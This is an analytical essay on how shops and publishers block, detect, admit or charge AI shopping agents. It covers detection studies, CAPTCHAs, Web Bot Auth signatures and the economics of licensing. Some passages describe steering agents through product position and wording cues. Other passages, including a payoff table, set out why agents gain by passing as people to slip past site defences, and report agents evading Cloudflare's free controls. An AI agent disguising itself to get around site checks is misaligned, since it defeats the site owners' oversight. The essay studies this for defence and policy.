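Zhao and Berman suggest that chatbots mentioned the blocked newspapers less often, so fewer people thought to visit them. That is hard to reconcile with how quickly visits fell, because a newspaper that blocked GPTBot in autumn 2023 could not remove its articles from a model OpenAI had already trained, and chatbots were sending very little traffic at the time. Zhao and Berman checked for other explanations. Before the blocks, visits were not falling faster at the newspapers that went on to block than at the others, and 19 of the 24 that blocked made no other change to robots.txt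 around the same time. Still, with so few newspapers, an unrelated change at several of them could account for part of the result.

The paper's main analysis stops in May 2024, before AI overviews and browsing agents were widely available, so it doesn't show what would happen if the review site blocked ChatGPT-User or Comet today. A block might now lose the site more visitors, because assistants send more than they did then, or it might preserve some visits by people who can't get the review any other way.

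## Whether shops and services gain or lose by admitting agents

Unlike the review site, the shop still earns money from an agent's visit if the agent buys a dehumidifier. The shop may lose the extra sale of a drain hose, the fee for a sponsored listing and direct contact with the buyer, but these may be worth less than the order.

Suppose the shop makes $40 on each machine, plus an average of $6 from hoses, warranties and paid listings when buyers visit the site themselves. If 100 buyers send agents and the shop admits them all, it makes $4,000. If it refuses the agents, it makes an average of $46 from each buyer who then visits the site and nothing from the rest. The shop earns more by refusing only if at least 87 of the 100 buyers visit.

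That threshold falls if the agent's company charges the shop for each sale. According to PYMNTS's *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026), 80% of merchants expect to pay a fee or commission on agent sales. With a fee of $7 per order, the shop would gain by refusing agents if 72 buyers came to it themselves. Later sales matter too, because a shop that knows the buyer can offer a replacement filter next year, while an agent may look for one at any shop.

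### Who refuses agents and who lets them in

Amazon has a large advertising business to protect. It earned $68 billion from advertising in 2025, about 10% of its revenue, according to TechSpot. Selling a listing costs much less than shipping a product, so advertising probably makes up a larger share of its profit than of its revenue. EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites* reports that Amazon has to filter out impressions caused by AI before it charges advertisers.

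Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, gave a different reason in 2025, complaining that outside agents tailor shopping poorly and often show wrong prices and delivery estimates (Fortune, 2025). But Amazon runs its own agents, including Buy for Me, which orders from other companies' shops. Gehan and McLaughlin report in *How Amazon Is Pulling Ahead of OpenAI With AI Shopping Agents* that Amazon's AI shopping drew complaints from small retailers. Amazon announced a $50 billion investment in OpenAI in February 2026, according to Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce*, but it has also moved to restrict OpenAI's agents.

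A shop that runs its own assistant can keep earning from sponsored products. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes a simulation in which a shopping assistant asked a question before an AI model chose a product. The model chose the sponsored product in 16 of 40 cases after a neutral question, and in 28 of 40 after a question designed to favour it. The targeted question led to a worse choice in 12 cases and never to a better one. The shoppers were simulated, so the experiment doesn't show how often real people would be swayed, but it shows how an assistant could steer a sale without displaying an advertisement.

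Walmart chose to admit outside agents. On 21 October 2026 it announced an Agent Gateway, which gives them a separate route into its shop. Walmart said its ordinary site is slow for agents and that they make mistakes there, according to EconoTimes' *Walmart Prepares AI Shopping Gateway With Customer Purchase Controls* (2026). Customers can give each assistant its own profile within their Walmart account. They can approve every order or set a spending limit, such as $50, $100 or $200, according to The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* (2026). The agent never receives the card details. In November Walmart opened its Black Friday offers to Meta's Muse, which can't see a customer's Walmart shopping history, according to AiSeek's *Walmart opens Black Friday shopping through Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026).

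Walmart probably admits Muse because people had downloaded it more than 10 million times by late October and it can't shop at Amazon. Walmart also keeps a good deal of control, because Muse can choose only from the products Walmart selects, though shoppers may expect it to search the whole range. *Your AI Shopping Assistant Chooses From What The Store Hands It* (Manic, 2026) points out that neither shoppers nor sellers can see how Walmart ranks those products.

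PYMNTS reports that Home Depot will admit agents only if they identify both themselves and the customer they act for, and that the retailer is discussing with Meta how Muse should do this.

Shopify, which supplies the software behind many independent shops, also let Muse in. It earns more when those shops sell more, and it has much less advertising to protect than Amazon. Goswami (2026), in *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents*, expects other companies to divide similarly, with those that sell advertisers access to shoppers keeping agents out. If agents compare every seller's price for the same dehumidifier, a small shop may win the order only by giving up most of its $40.

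Expedia's technology chief, Ramana Thumu, said the company wants to make its app as easy as possible for agents to use, according to The Information. Expedia earns commission on bookings, so it gains when an agent completes one. But it is an intermediary, and an agent could perhaps search Expedia and then book directly with the hotel. Expedia seems to be betting that using one site with thousands of hotels will be more convenient for agents than going to each hotel's own site.

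### Whether a blocked agent takes its customer elsewhere

Amazon's policy makes sense if most blocked customers come back in person, but *If you block an AI agent* (Ginzburg, 2026) argues that they won't. An agent that can't finish a booking on one site will finish it on another, and the customer may never learn that the first site was an option. The agent may also remember which site worked for that customer. The paper adds that AI companies train agents on sites where tasks can succeed, so future models may ignore sites that block them.

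Ginzburg, who runs Encore AI, a company that builds AI agents for businesses, gives no sales figures. Encore sent simulated assistants to more than 1,500 organisations and found that 26% blocked agents that identified themselves. The test doesn't show where customers went when their agents were blocked.

The argument for admitting agents is most convincing when the customer has no shop in mind. If someone asks for any quiet dehumidifier under $250, an agent that can't open one shop's site will probably recommend a dehumidifier from another. But a customer who asks for a filter from a particular shop, perhaps to use a gift card, will learn that the agent failed and can visit the shop themselves.

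Evidence from Muse suggests that the loss also depends on a shop's size. According to *Meta's shopping agent must fill its top 5 picks with well-known merchants* (Rijo, 2026), an instruction file obtained by the publication State of Brand limits Muse to checking three web stores per request and requires it to fill its top five picks with well-known merchants. A small shop that blocks Muse may lose little, because Muse would seldom have checked it. A well-known shop that blocks Muse gives up a place that a competitor will probably take.

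Little business is at stake so far. Bain, a consultancy, reports that AI accounts for up to a quarter of referrals at some retailers but less than 1% of total traffic. Its share of sales may be higher, since Fortune cites early signs from the data company Similarweb that shoppers sent by ChatGPT are more likely to buy than those sent by Google. Even so, a shop that lost all these visitors would lose few sales unless they bought far more than other visitors. For now, Amazon can refuse agents without risking much of its business, but that would change if agents handled a large share of shopping.

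### What an agent finds when it arrives

*Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) gives more detailed evidence on how shops receive agents. Its benchmark keeps the task fixed and varies the shop, whereas most tests of shopping agents give several agents the same site. It checks whether an agent can get into the site, whether the site states enough for the agent to decide, and whether anything would later prove what the agent had agreed to.

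On 30 September 2026 the researchers tried to open the home pages of 555 merchants with a simple page-requesting program and an automated browser. Both identified themselves by name and made no attempt to get around barriers. At 105 sites (18.9%), neither could read the page. The share was 8% for lodging, 29% for retail and 43% for travel, though the travel figure rests on only 35 sites. The merchants were clients that two payment processors name publicly, so large brands are probably overrepresented.

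The researchers also examined an airline, a resort, a hotel and a subscription service that ships hardware. For each, they wrote a buyer's instruction with a budget and a refund or cancellation condition. Three of the four sites refused the labelled programs at the pages with the offers, but an AI assistant in a person's ordinary browser could read those pages on all three. This fits Ginzburg's complaint that current defences stop honest agents and let others through. It doesn't prove that the label caused the refusals, because the researchers sent no unlabelled program for comparison and the person approved each step in the ordinary browser.

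Even with access, an agent couldn't confirm that the offer on any of the four sites met the buyer's instruction, because none of them stated its terms clearly enough. The resort gave a nightly rate without saying how much tax it would add, and the airline had two refund pages that seemed to conflict.

The same problem appeared in a larger test of 330 merchants, nearly all retailers. Fixed rules could establish the full price from the pages at only 18 of them. They couldn't at 178, mostly because of tax, and the results for the rest were inconclusive. An agent with a firm limit of $250 may therefore be unable to determine whether it can buy a dehumidifier listed at $239, since 8% sales tax would raise the price to $258.

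The rules were probably too strict. When an AI model rechecked a sample of verdicts on prices, delivery and returns, it agreed with only 57% of the failures. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues also have a commercial interest, because their company has a partner that runs a shopping agent and supplied 240 of the 330 merchants. Still, a shop can check the finding on its own pages and fix the problem by stating tax, delivery and return terms beside the price.

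In the four detailed tests, the agent's own record was the only evidence of the terms available before purchase. If the buyer later complained that the refund was smaller than promised, neither the buyer nor the shop would have an independent record of what the agent had read.

### Position, labels and wording

Once an agent can read several offers, a shop needs to know what makes the agent choose one. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* reports an experiment with a mock shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four. The researchers randomly changed the products' positions, labels, prices and ratings, creating 500 arrangements for each of eight kinds of product. A model received a screenshot and had to buy one item for a typical person.

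They then fitted a formula that gives each product a score, U, built from its price, rating, position and labels. The chance that the agent chooses product j is

exp(U_j) / (exp(U_1) + exp(U_2) + … + exp(U_8))

The table shows the chance that an agent will choose a product after each change, if it would otherwise choose that product 10% of the time. The figures in the two top-row lines come from applying the published scores to the same formula.

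| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Top row instead of bottom | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.6% |
| Top row with "Sponsored" label | 24.8% | 19.8% | 10.8% |

A seller who pays for a labelled place in the top row gains a lot with Claude or GPT-4.1 and almost nothing with Gemini. Sellers can't work out the best position once and rely on it, because the best column also differed between models, and one update to Gemini shifted its bias from the bottom row to the top.

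For Claude, the scores imply that a product in the top row could cost about twice as much and sell equally well. The top row adds 1.224 to a product's score, while multiplying its price by p subtracts 1.623 × ln(p), so the two effects cancel when p = exp(1.224/1.623), or about 2.13. I would not set prices by that figure, since the experiment changed prices only modestly, but position clearly mattered a great deal.

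The effects also remained when the models received a plain ranked list of product data instead of a web page, and telling them to ignore position made little difference. In arrangements like Walmart's, the shop supplies the list. A shop that loses its sponsored listings could charge sellers for a higher rank instead, and it would have a reason to leave off the "Sponsored" label. Walmart (2025) was already planning "advertising strategies tailored for agents", though it did not say that they would involve paid ranking.

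Sellers can also influence agents through product descriptions. In the same study, an AI model rewrote one product's description without inventing features. This raised the product's share of purchases by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on which model did the buying. Most rewrites made no clear difference, but one raised a mousepad's share by 21.8 points. Only one seller rewrote a description at a time, so the gains could shrink if every seller did it.

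Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured how large a price increase a single sentence can offset. They gave models two matched products, added a sentence to one, and raised that product's price until the models chose it only half the time. At equal prices, six kinds of wording looked equally strong, because the models chose the product with the added sentence at least 95% of the time for each. But the price increase needed to cancel the effect ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%, or about $3 to $43 on a $200 product.

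Some of these sentences give an agent a fair reason to choose a product, such as a claim that 10,000 customers bought it, but others only rephrase a fact. "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" had one of the largest effects when the rival's description said that one in ten buyers returns the product, which means the same thing. A seller may therefore gain more from rewording a return rate than from a modest price cut. Both experiments used older models, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, so the exact figures probably don't apply to current agents.

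### Buying through an interface made for agents

A shop can spare agents the screenshots and clicking by offering them functions to call. WebMCP, a proposed standard that engineers at Google and Microsoft have been drafting, lets a web page do this inside the user's browser. The page describes each function to the browser, roughly like this:

```
{
  "name": "search_products",
  "description": "Find products by type, price and noise level",
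  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "query": { "type": "string" },
      "max_price": { "type": "number" },
      "max_decibels": { "type": "number" }
    }
  }
}
```

The agent fills in the values, and the page's own code runs the search and returns the results. The function runs on a page the customer has open, so it can use their existing login. Sites could also advertise in the function's description. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) reports that when agents chose between similar tools, empty praise such as "world-class" influenced them as much as claims they could check.

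Other protocols let an assistant deal with the shop's server directly. Google developed the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) with Walmart, Shopify, Etsy and Target, according to RetailWire. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) adds signed records of what the buyer authorised. With both, buying the dehumidifier might go like this:

1. The assistant reads the shop's UCP profile, a file at a fixed address that describes what the shop's system supports.
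2. It requests dehumidifiers under $250, and the shop returns prices, noise levels and stock.
3. It starts a checkout with the chosen machine and the buyer's address. The shop calculates tax and delivery and signs the resulting offer.
4. The buyer approves the total by signing a "Cart Mandate". A buyer who won't be available can sign an "Intent Mandate" beforehand, which sets limits for the agent.
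5. The payment goes through, and the shop sends the machine and a receipt.

The signed offer in step 3 gives the agent a full price to check against the budget, and both sides a record if they later disagree. It doesn't show that the agent chose well, since the signatures would be just as valid if the buyer wanted a quiet machine and the agent picked a loud one.

The shop also keeps part of its relationship with the customer. Under UCP, it remains the merchant of record, the business legally responsible for the sale, and keeps the customer's data, according to *The Checkout Wars*. RetailWire adds that the shop can put offers and loyalty prompts into the conversation, so it could still suggest a drain hose, although the assistant determines whether the buyer sees the suggestion.

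Few shops are ready for such a purchase:

| Interface | Purpose | Adoption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WebMCP | Functions on a page open in the browser | Early preview in Chrome from February 2026; de Valois-Franklin and colleagues did not test for it |
| UCP | Shopping and checkout through the shop's server | Profiles on 28 of 429 sites, 21 of them linked to one shop-software platform |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) | Checkout between an assistant and a shop | Launched with ChatGPT's Instant Checkout in September 2025; OpenAI removed that feature in March 2026 |
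| AP2 | Signed proof of what the buyer authorised | Not counted by de Valois-Franklin and colleagues |

The UCP count suggests that adoption depends heavily on the companies that supply shop software, since one supplier can add a profile to thousands of shops at once. But a profile doesn't guarantee useful data. PYMNTS reports that only 15% of merchants have product data ready for agents to read. An agent can't find a quiet dehumidifier through any protocol if the shop hasn't recorded how loud its machines are.

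## Whether sites can tell agents from people and from one another

Walmart allows Meta's Muse agent on its site and Amazon does not, but either policy works only if the site can recognise Muse. An agent that identifies itself is easy to recognise, but one that uses an ordinary browser looks much like a person to the site's server. Cloudflare's free blocking tools missed most of the agents in a recent test. For now, researchers can distinguish such agents from people by how they type and scroll.

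### Names, addresses and browser traits

The simplest check is to read the user-agent string, which works for an agent with its own name, such as Google-Agent. In *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*, Manic (2026) explains that Muse had no such name for Amazon to list in robots.txt, so Amazon relied on its conditions of use. A local agent usually sends an ordinary browser's name.

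A visitor's network address is harder to fake. Shoppers rarely browse from a data centre, so a request from a data centre suggests a crawler or a cloud agent. But an agent on a home computer uses the home connection, and a person with a VPN may seem to be in a data centre. Many customers of a cloud platform also share the same addresses. Cloudflare warns that a site that blocks the whole platform because of one attack also blocks honest users "who just want to order pizza".

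The site can then compare technical traits. When a browser sets up an encrypted connection, it sends a list of the encryption methods it supports, and Chrome, Safari and simple page-fetching programs send different lists. If a visitor claims to be Safari but sends another program's list, the claim is probably false. Scripts on the page can also read the screen size, installed fonts, time zone and number of processor cores. Together these traits form a browser fingerprint.

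TinyFish's *the structured surface*, a vendor's newsletter, mentions a June 2026 study that combined network and encryption traits, and concludes that telling agents apart is getting easier. That is plausible for simple programs and for cloud agents, whose machines tend to be alike, but less so for an agent in the customer's own browser. Such an agent has Chrome's encryption traits because it is using Chrome, and it has the customer's screen and fonts.

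### How agents type, scroll and click

Sites can currently tell more from a visitor's behaviour on the page. In the FP-Agent study of May 2026, Wang and colleagues ran seven agents 1,000 times each on their dummy website. Five came from large AI companies: OpenAI's Atlas and ChatGPT Agent, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet and Meta's Manus. The other two, Browser Use and Skyvern, are open-source. The agents booked flights, shopped and replied to a forum post, and 56 students did the same tasks on their own computers.

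The researchers recorded 418 browser traits and 50 features of behaviour in each session. They used most of the sessions to train a program, called a classifier, to guess whether a person or an agent produced a session, and which agent, and kept a fifth for testing. In a second experiment, they trained it on two of the three tasks and tested it on the third.

They scored the classifier with a measure called F1. For Comet, precision is the share of sessions labelled "Comet" that really were Comet's, and recall is the share of Comet's sessions that the classifier found. F1 combines the two:

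F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A score of 1 means no mistakes. The table gives the averages over all kinds of visitor:

| Information used | Familiar tasks | A task left out of training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Browser traits | 0.82 | Not tested |
| Behaviour | 0.999 | 0.63 to 0.80 |
| Both | 1.000 | 0.93 to 0.97 |

Browser traits did worst because Atlas, Browser Use and Claude had the same fingerprint when they ran on the same Mac. Even 0.82 may be too high for ordinary use, where a local agent runs on its customer's computer and could share that person's fingerprint. No agent shared a fingerprint with a person in the test, because the students used their own computers and the local agents used the researchers' machines.

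The agents behaved very differently from the students. Four agents usually filled a text field all at once. The other three typed, but averaged only 1 to 10 milliseconds between keys, far less than any student. The students' timing also varied much more, and they often pressed one key before releasing the last. No agent moved the mouse pointer across the page; the pointer appeared where the agent clicked.

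Many people would also look unusual by these standards. Someone on a phone has no mouse pointer, a password manager fills in fields without typing, and people who control a computer by keyboard or voice may hardly use a mouse. The study's 56 undergraduates can't represent all these users.

A classifier with a perfect score on this test could still make many mistakes on a busy site, because the test included only about 109 student sessions. A classifier that wrongly flagged 2.7% of people would still have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes on all 109 (0.973 to the power of 109 is about 0.05). Suppose the dehumidifier shop has 10,000 visits a month, 100 of them from agents. With that error rate, the shop would catch the 100 agents but also stop about 267 people. The true error rate may be much lower, but the shop's owner would want to know it before blocking anyone automatically.

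Detection also takes time. The classifier kept improving for about three minutes when it used behaviour alone, and for about one minute when it used both kinds of information. Most of the agents finished a task within three minutes, so a shop that waits for a confident answer may get it only after the agent has put an item in the basket. The shop could still ask for a person's confirmation at checkout.

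Wang and colleagues expect an arms race. The agents they tested did not actively try to avoid detection, and most of the clues came from how their makers happened to build the software. An ordinary update could remove some of them, and ChatGPT Agent's browser traits changed during the study. The classifier also can't identify an agent it wasn't trained on. If agents start to behave more like people, sites will have to retrain their detectors often and act on weaker clues, which would probably stop more real customers.

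Most sites don't have anything like FP-Agent. When the researchers turned on Cloudflare's free controls for AI bots, they fully blocked only Manus. The controls also blocked some requests from the servers of Anthropic, Perplexity and OpenAI, but those companies' agents still finished their tasks. Cloudflare lists Manus as a verified bot, so the controls probably recognised it because it identified itself. The test did not cover Cloudflare's paid service, which may do better.

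### CAPTCHAs and proof-of-work

A site that isn't sure about a visitor can set a challenge, such as a CAPTCHA. Mozilla says that AI solves these puzzles faster than people do, and research cited by de Valois-Franklin and colleagues found that challenges do not reliably stop agents. CAPTCHAs still interrupt agents often enough that Amazon's cloud division, AWS, advertises a remedy in *Reduce CAPTCHAs for AI agents browsing the web with Web Bot Auth*.

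An agent that can solve a CAPTCHA may still be blocked. The CAPTCHA service may also check the visitor's address and browser traits, and reject a correct answer if those look suspicious. The agent's maker may also have told it to leave puzzles to the user. The CAPTCHA then stops that agent but lets through one from a less scrupulous maker.

Some sites set a proof-of-work challenge instead, which the visitor's browser solves without the person doing anything. The site sends a random text. The browser combines it with a number, puts the combination through a scrambling function called a hash, and repeats this with new numbers until the result begins with k binary zeros. It can only guess, and each guess succeeds with probability 1/2^k, so it needs 2^k guesses on average. The site can check the answer with a single calculation.

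With k = 20, that is about a million guesses, or one second for a computer that makes a million a second. If the shop required a new proof for every page, an agent that opened 15 pages would lose 15 seconds. A crawler that copied ten million pages would need about 116 days of computing, though 1,000 machines could finish in under three hours. Proof-of-work therefore increases the computing needed for bulk copying, but it also delays people with old phones the most. It can't distinguish an agent from a person, because the same browser solves the problem either way.

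### Agents stopped by accident

Meta had an arrangement with Walmart that let Muse shop there, according to Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026). Walmart's site still sometimes stopped agents with prompts to verify that they were human. ClawBeat's *The next hurdle for AI agents* (2026), a summary of TechCrunch's reporting from October, describes this as inadvertent. Walmart's older bot defences couldn't distinguish a customer's agent from an attacker's software.

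Slides prepared for the IETF about reCAPTCHA, Google's CAPTCHA service, explain how this happens. Abusers rely heavily on automation, so systems that fight abuse try hard to detect it. Agents are automation too, which makes them "guilty by association". The slides conclude that agents will need special treatment to succeed. Walmart's separate gateway for agents, announced two weeks after the TechCrunch report, is one example.

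Early users increasingly complain that sites block their agents at the last moment, according to 24matins' *Les protections anti-bot deviennent le nouveau mur des agents IA* (2026). A late refusal is worse for the shop than an early one, since the customer has already chosen something. The site may have a stricter check at checkout, or its detector may need a minute or two of behaviour to identify an agent.

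Nobody has published a good estimate of how often sites refuse agents by accident. Some of the merchants that turned away labelled programs in the test by de Valois-Franklin and colleagues may not have meant to, but an outsider can't tell from a refusal whether the owner intended it.

### How an agent signs a request

An agent can avoid some of these mistakes by proving who operates it. Web Bot Auth, a draft standard at the IETF, does this with a digital signature. The operator holds two related keys: a private key that makes signatures and a public key that can check them but can't make them. A signed visit to the dehumidifier shop goes roughly like this:

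1. The operator publishes its public key at a fixed address on its own website and keeps the private key secret.
2. When the agent requests a page, the operator's software signs a short text that includes the shop's domain name and an expiry time.
3. The shop's CDN fetches the operator's public key, or uses a copy it already has, and checks the signature.
4. If the signature is valid, the CDN applies the shop's rule for that operator, which may be to admit the agent, limit its requests or refuse it.

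The request itself might look like this, with the key's identifier and the signature shortened:

```
GET /dehumidifiers HTTP/1.1
Host: shop.example
Signature-Agent: "https://agent.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "signature-agent");
  created=1796428800;expires=1796428860;
  keyid="poqk...";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:jdq0...:
```

The third line gives the website where the CDN can find the key. The next lines specify that the signature covers the shop's domain ("@authority") and the operator's address, and that it expires after 60 seconds. Someone who copied the signature couldn't use it at another shop, or anywhere after it expired. A user-agent string is easier to fake, because anyone can type "ChatGPT-User".

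Arkose Labs' *Our response to the OpenAI-led open letter on cyber defense* reports that Arkose, Akamai, Cloudflare and Amazon's web firewall already check these signatures on live traffic. Amazon also issues signing credentials to agents that use its cloud browser.

### What the signature leaves out

A valid signature proves that the request came from someone who holds the private key for agent.example. If OpenAI owns that domain, the shop knows it is dealing with OpenAI, but if the owner is unknown, the shop can tell only that the same operator has visited before. Companies such as Cloudflare therefore add their own lists of trusted operators, which raises the gatekeeping problem that Hogg and Hwang describe.

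The signature may also identify only the company that rents out the browser. In Cloudflare's *The age of agents*, a "signed agent" is one that end users direct and whose browsing platform signs the requests. Thousands of developers may share such a platform. Lee and Becker remark that you might trust Stripe, the payments company, without trusting everyone who has built Stripe's tools into "a weekend project". They propose that the platform add a line naming the operator behind the request:

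```
Forwarded: for="openai"
```

The platform adds this line to describe somebody else, so the line is only as reliable as the platform. A shop that trusts the platform can apply its own rule for OpenAI, but for other shops the line is little more reliable than a user-agent string.

A signature doesn't show who is using the agent. A signed request from Muse could come from a loyal customer or from a thief who has entered that customer's password. A site also can't predict an agent's behaviour from its signature, because an honest operator's agent can still misread a page or follow instructions that a stranger has planted there. TinyFish writes that a site can verify that an agent was authorised to buy "and still have no idea whether it understood what its human wanted".

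A signature lets a site judge an operator by its agents' past behaviour. If an agent floods a shop with requests, the shop can limit the operator's next visit. Cloudflare's Verified label also depends on behaviour. Its two conditions are that an operator represents itself honestly and does not abuse the access it gets.

### Hashed User ID and Trusted Agent Delegation

A shop may trust Meta and still have trouble with one of Meta's users. Rijo reports that Cloudflare's new controls for blocking or otherwise acting against a single abusive user rely on a Hashed User ID. A hash function always turns the same input into the same string, and recovering the input from the string is practically impossible. If an account that keeps making false refund claims always arrives with the string 7f3a, the shop can refuse 7f3a without learning the user's name.

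Much depends on what goes into the hash. Consider two ways of making such an ID, where H is the hash function and k is a secret that only the operator has:

ID = H(k, user)

ID = H(k, user, site)

With the first formula, every site receives the same string for the same user, so the dehumidifier shop and a pharmacy could combine their records of a customer. With the second, each site receives a different string, so they can't match their records. The IETF's *Web bot auth Glossary* (2025) calls a related property unlinkability, meaning that a site can't connect several visits by the same agent. A shop that needs to ban a repeat cheat must be able to connect the cheat's visits to its own site, but it doesn't need to know what the cheat does elsewhere.

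An ID of this kind identifies an account with the agent's operator rather than a person. Someone whose account the shop has banned could open another one with Meta or switch to a rival's agent, so the ban works only as well as the operators' checks on new accounts. The shop also can't tell from the ID that this is the customer who bought a machine last year, so the customer still has to log in or link the two accounts to get a loyalty discount.

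Cloudflare's post, by Becker, places identity on a scale with four levels. A scale suits the problem better than a single rule because the sites in this dispute need very different amounts of information. The site with the dehumidifier review doesn't need to know who is reading it, while a brokerage must be sure whose money it is moving. An operator that sent a customer's full identity to both would give the review site far more information than it needs.

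Becker also announced a coalition called Trusted Agent Delegation, which will take the work to the IETF and other standards bodies. Cloudflare has not named the members, so it is hard to judge whether the companies that run the agents support it. A month earlier, Meta, Walmart, Stripe and others began work on an open standard for communication between agents and businesses, according to ClawBeat. If the two efforts produce different systems, large shops can support both, but small ones will probably use whichever their CDN or shop software includes.

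### Accountability and privacy

According to Cloudflare, a system for limiting requests can be decentralised, anonymous or accountable, but only two of these at once. Web Bot Auth is decentralised because any operator can publish a key, and it makes operators accountable, but they lose their anonymity. An open page with no checks is decentralised and anonymous, but its owner cannot hold anyone accountable.

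Anonymous credentials keep visitors both anonymous and accountable, but a site then has to trust whoever issues them. In a simple version, called a blind signature, a customer's software picks a random number m and hides it by multiplying it by r^e, where r is a second random number and e is part of the issuer's public key. The issuer signs the hidden number by raising it to a private power d:

(m × r^e)^d = m^d × r

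The keys e and d are chosen so that raising a number to the power e and then to the power d gives the number back, when all the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a fixed large number. The customer's software divides by r, the random number that hid m from the issuer, and keeps m^d, a valid signature on m. A site can check the signature, but the site and the issuer can't trace it to the customer even if they share their records.

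An agent platform could give each customer 20 of these tokens an hour, and sites could accept each token once. A runaway agent would soon use up its allowance, but a customer ordering a pizza wouldn't notice the limit. Unlike the Hashed User ID, this simple version wouldn't let a shop ban the person behind last week's false refund claim, because nothing connects last week's token to today's.

PACT, the browser makers' token scheme, has a similar aim, as Constantin explains in *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge* (2026).

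### Agents on the user's own computer

Becker's proposals mainly concern agents in the cloud, where the operator controls the machine and can sign every request. They are harder to apply to an agent on a customer's laptop. If the agent's maker put the same private key in every copy, anyone could extract it and sign requests in the maker's name. If the maker's server signed each request instead, the maker could learn every site the agent visited. A separate key for each customer would avoid both problems, but a site could use that key to track the customer across visits.

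Makers of local agents have therefore had technical as well as commercial reasons not to sign their requests. Wang and colleagues list Atlas, Comet, Browser Use and Skyvern as agents that don't use Web Bot Auth, and all four run locally. Since *Amazon v. Perplexity*, running locally has also had legal appeal.

### Why an honest agent may do worse

An employee of Arkose Labs, which sells bot detection, asked Meta's chatbot Muse why it doesn't identify itself to websites. Muse answered that no standard exists for doing so, that behaviour is what matters, and that sites would block it if it did. This answer is not a statement by Meta. Arkose rightly disputes the claim that no standard exists, since Web Bot Auth is already in use, but the concern about being blocked is harder to dismiss.

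Suppose that a completed errand is worth 1 to the agent's maker, that following a site's terms for agents costs c, and that the site catches and stops a disguised agent with probability d. The value of a visit to the maker is then:

| | Agent identifies itself | Agent passes for a person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Site refuses all agents it recognises | 0: the agent fails | 1 − d: it often gets in, and the site can hold nobody responsible |
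| Site admits identified agents on its terms | 1 − c: it gets in, and the site can act against one bad user | 1 − d: it often gets in without following the terms |

If a site refuses all agents, an honest agent always fails, so an agent does better by hiding unless the site catches every disguised agent. If a site admits agents, an agent does better by being honest when the share of the errand's value it loses by following the terms is smaller than the chance of being caught in disguise. For example, if following the terms takes away a tenth of the errand's value, the site needs to catch only slightly more than one disguised agent in ten. To get honest agents, a site therefore has to both admit them on easy terms and catch at least some of the disguised ones.

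Current tools may detect fewer than one in ten agents. In the test of Cloudflare's free controls, the controls stopped none of the four agents that don't sign requests from doing their tasks, and the one agent that failed had probably given its real name. Four agents are too few for a reliable detection rate, but the test would have shown their makers that agents can avoid being blocked by not identifying themselves.

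A penalty for getting caught could deter agents from hiding what they are. If the site catches one disguised agent in ten, and the penalty equals the value of nine errands to its maker, then hiding is worth 0.9 − 0.1 × 9 = 0, no better than being refused. Cloudflare can impose a penalty of that size on a well-known company, because a bot that loses its trusted status loses it across many sites at once, but an unknown operator has no status to lose. Wang and colleagues also note that agents using Web Bot Auth can choose when to sign, so an operator could identify itself at Walmart but not at Amazon.

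Cloudflare's own rules don't consistently reward honest agents. Lee and Becker hope for a web where "being honest about what you do earns you more access, not less", but in the same post they announced that a Verified bot would no longer get in by default. Cloudflare blocks agents by default on pages with advertisements, so an agent that identifies itself gains no access there, while a disguised one may be able to read the page.

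The reCAPTCHA slides at the IETF are more optimistic, saying that incentives are aligned because users, agents and sites all want the visit to succeed. This fairly describes Walmart. According to The Straits Times, Walmart's agent profiles keep an agent's purchases separate from the customer's own orders. Walmart can then identify both the agent and the customer without a new web-wide standard, and the agent's maker has a good reason to use the official route because it leads to a completed order.

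A dehumidifier review site that doesn't sell the products gains nothing from an agent that identifies itself, reads the page and leaves. The site therefore has no reason to admit the agent, and the agent's maker has no reason to identify it honestly. That would change if the maker paid the site for the page.

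## Whether payment by AI companies can replace advertising

A reader who opens the dehumidifier review earns the site about two cents from advertising, so an AI company wouldn't have to pay much to replace that revenue. A few publishers already receive tens of millions of dollars a year from AI companies. But most sites that use one well-known paywall for bots have earned nothing from it, and several publishers in a Google trial received less than 0.1% of what they earn from advertising.

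### Negotiated licences

The largest sums come from contracts between one publisher and one AI company. Each contract sets what the company may do with the articles, such as train a model on them or quote them in answers, and how much it will pay. The publisher then supplies the articles or lets the company's bots access its site. News Corp's five-year deal with OpenAI is worth more than $250 million, or about $50 million a year. Such deals go mostly to the largest groups, which keep the whole fee because no intermediary takes a share (Rijo, 2026, *Prebid maps 4 AI payment models for publishers, from $0.001 a page*).

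Cloudflare counted more than 50 major licensing agreements in the year to July 2026 (Lagonsin, 2026, *Cloudflare tightens AI crawler controls for publishers*), which is a small number for the whole web.

Yelp comes closest to replacing lost advertising with other income. On 24 July 2026 it licensed its reviews, photos and business information to OpenAI for an undisclosed price, according to PPC Land. Two weeks later it reported that quarterly revenue from restaurant and retail advertising had fallen 10% to $102 million, a loss of about $11 million. Its "other revenue", which includes data licensing and subscription software, had nearly doubled to $33 million, a gain of about $16 million. Licensing accounts for only part of that gain, and the quarter ended before the OpenAI deal began. Yelp also gets its reviews free from users, unlike the dehumidifier site, which has to pay its testers.

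### Pay per crawl

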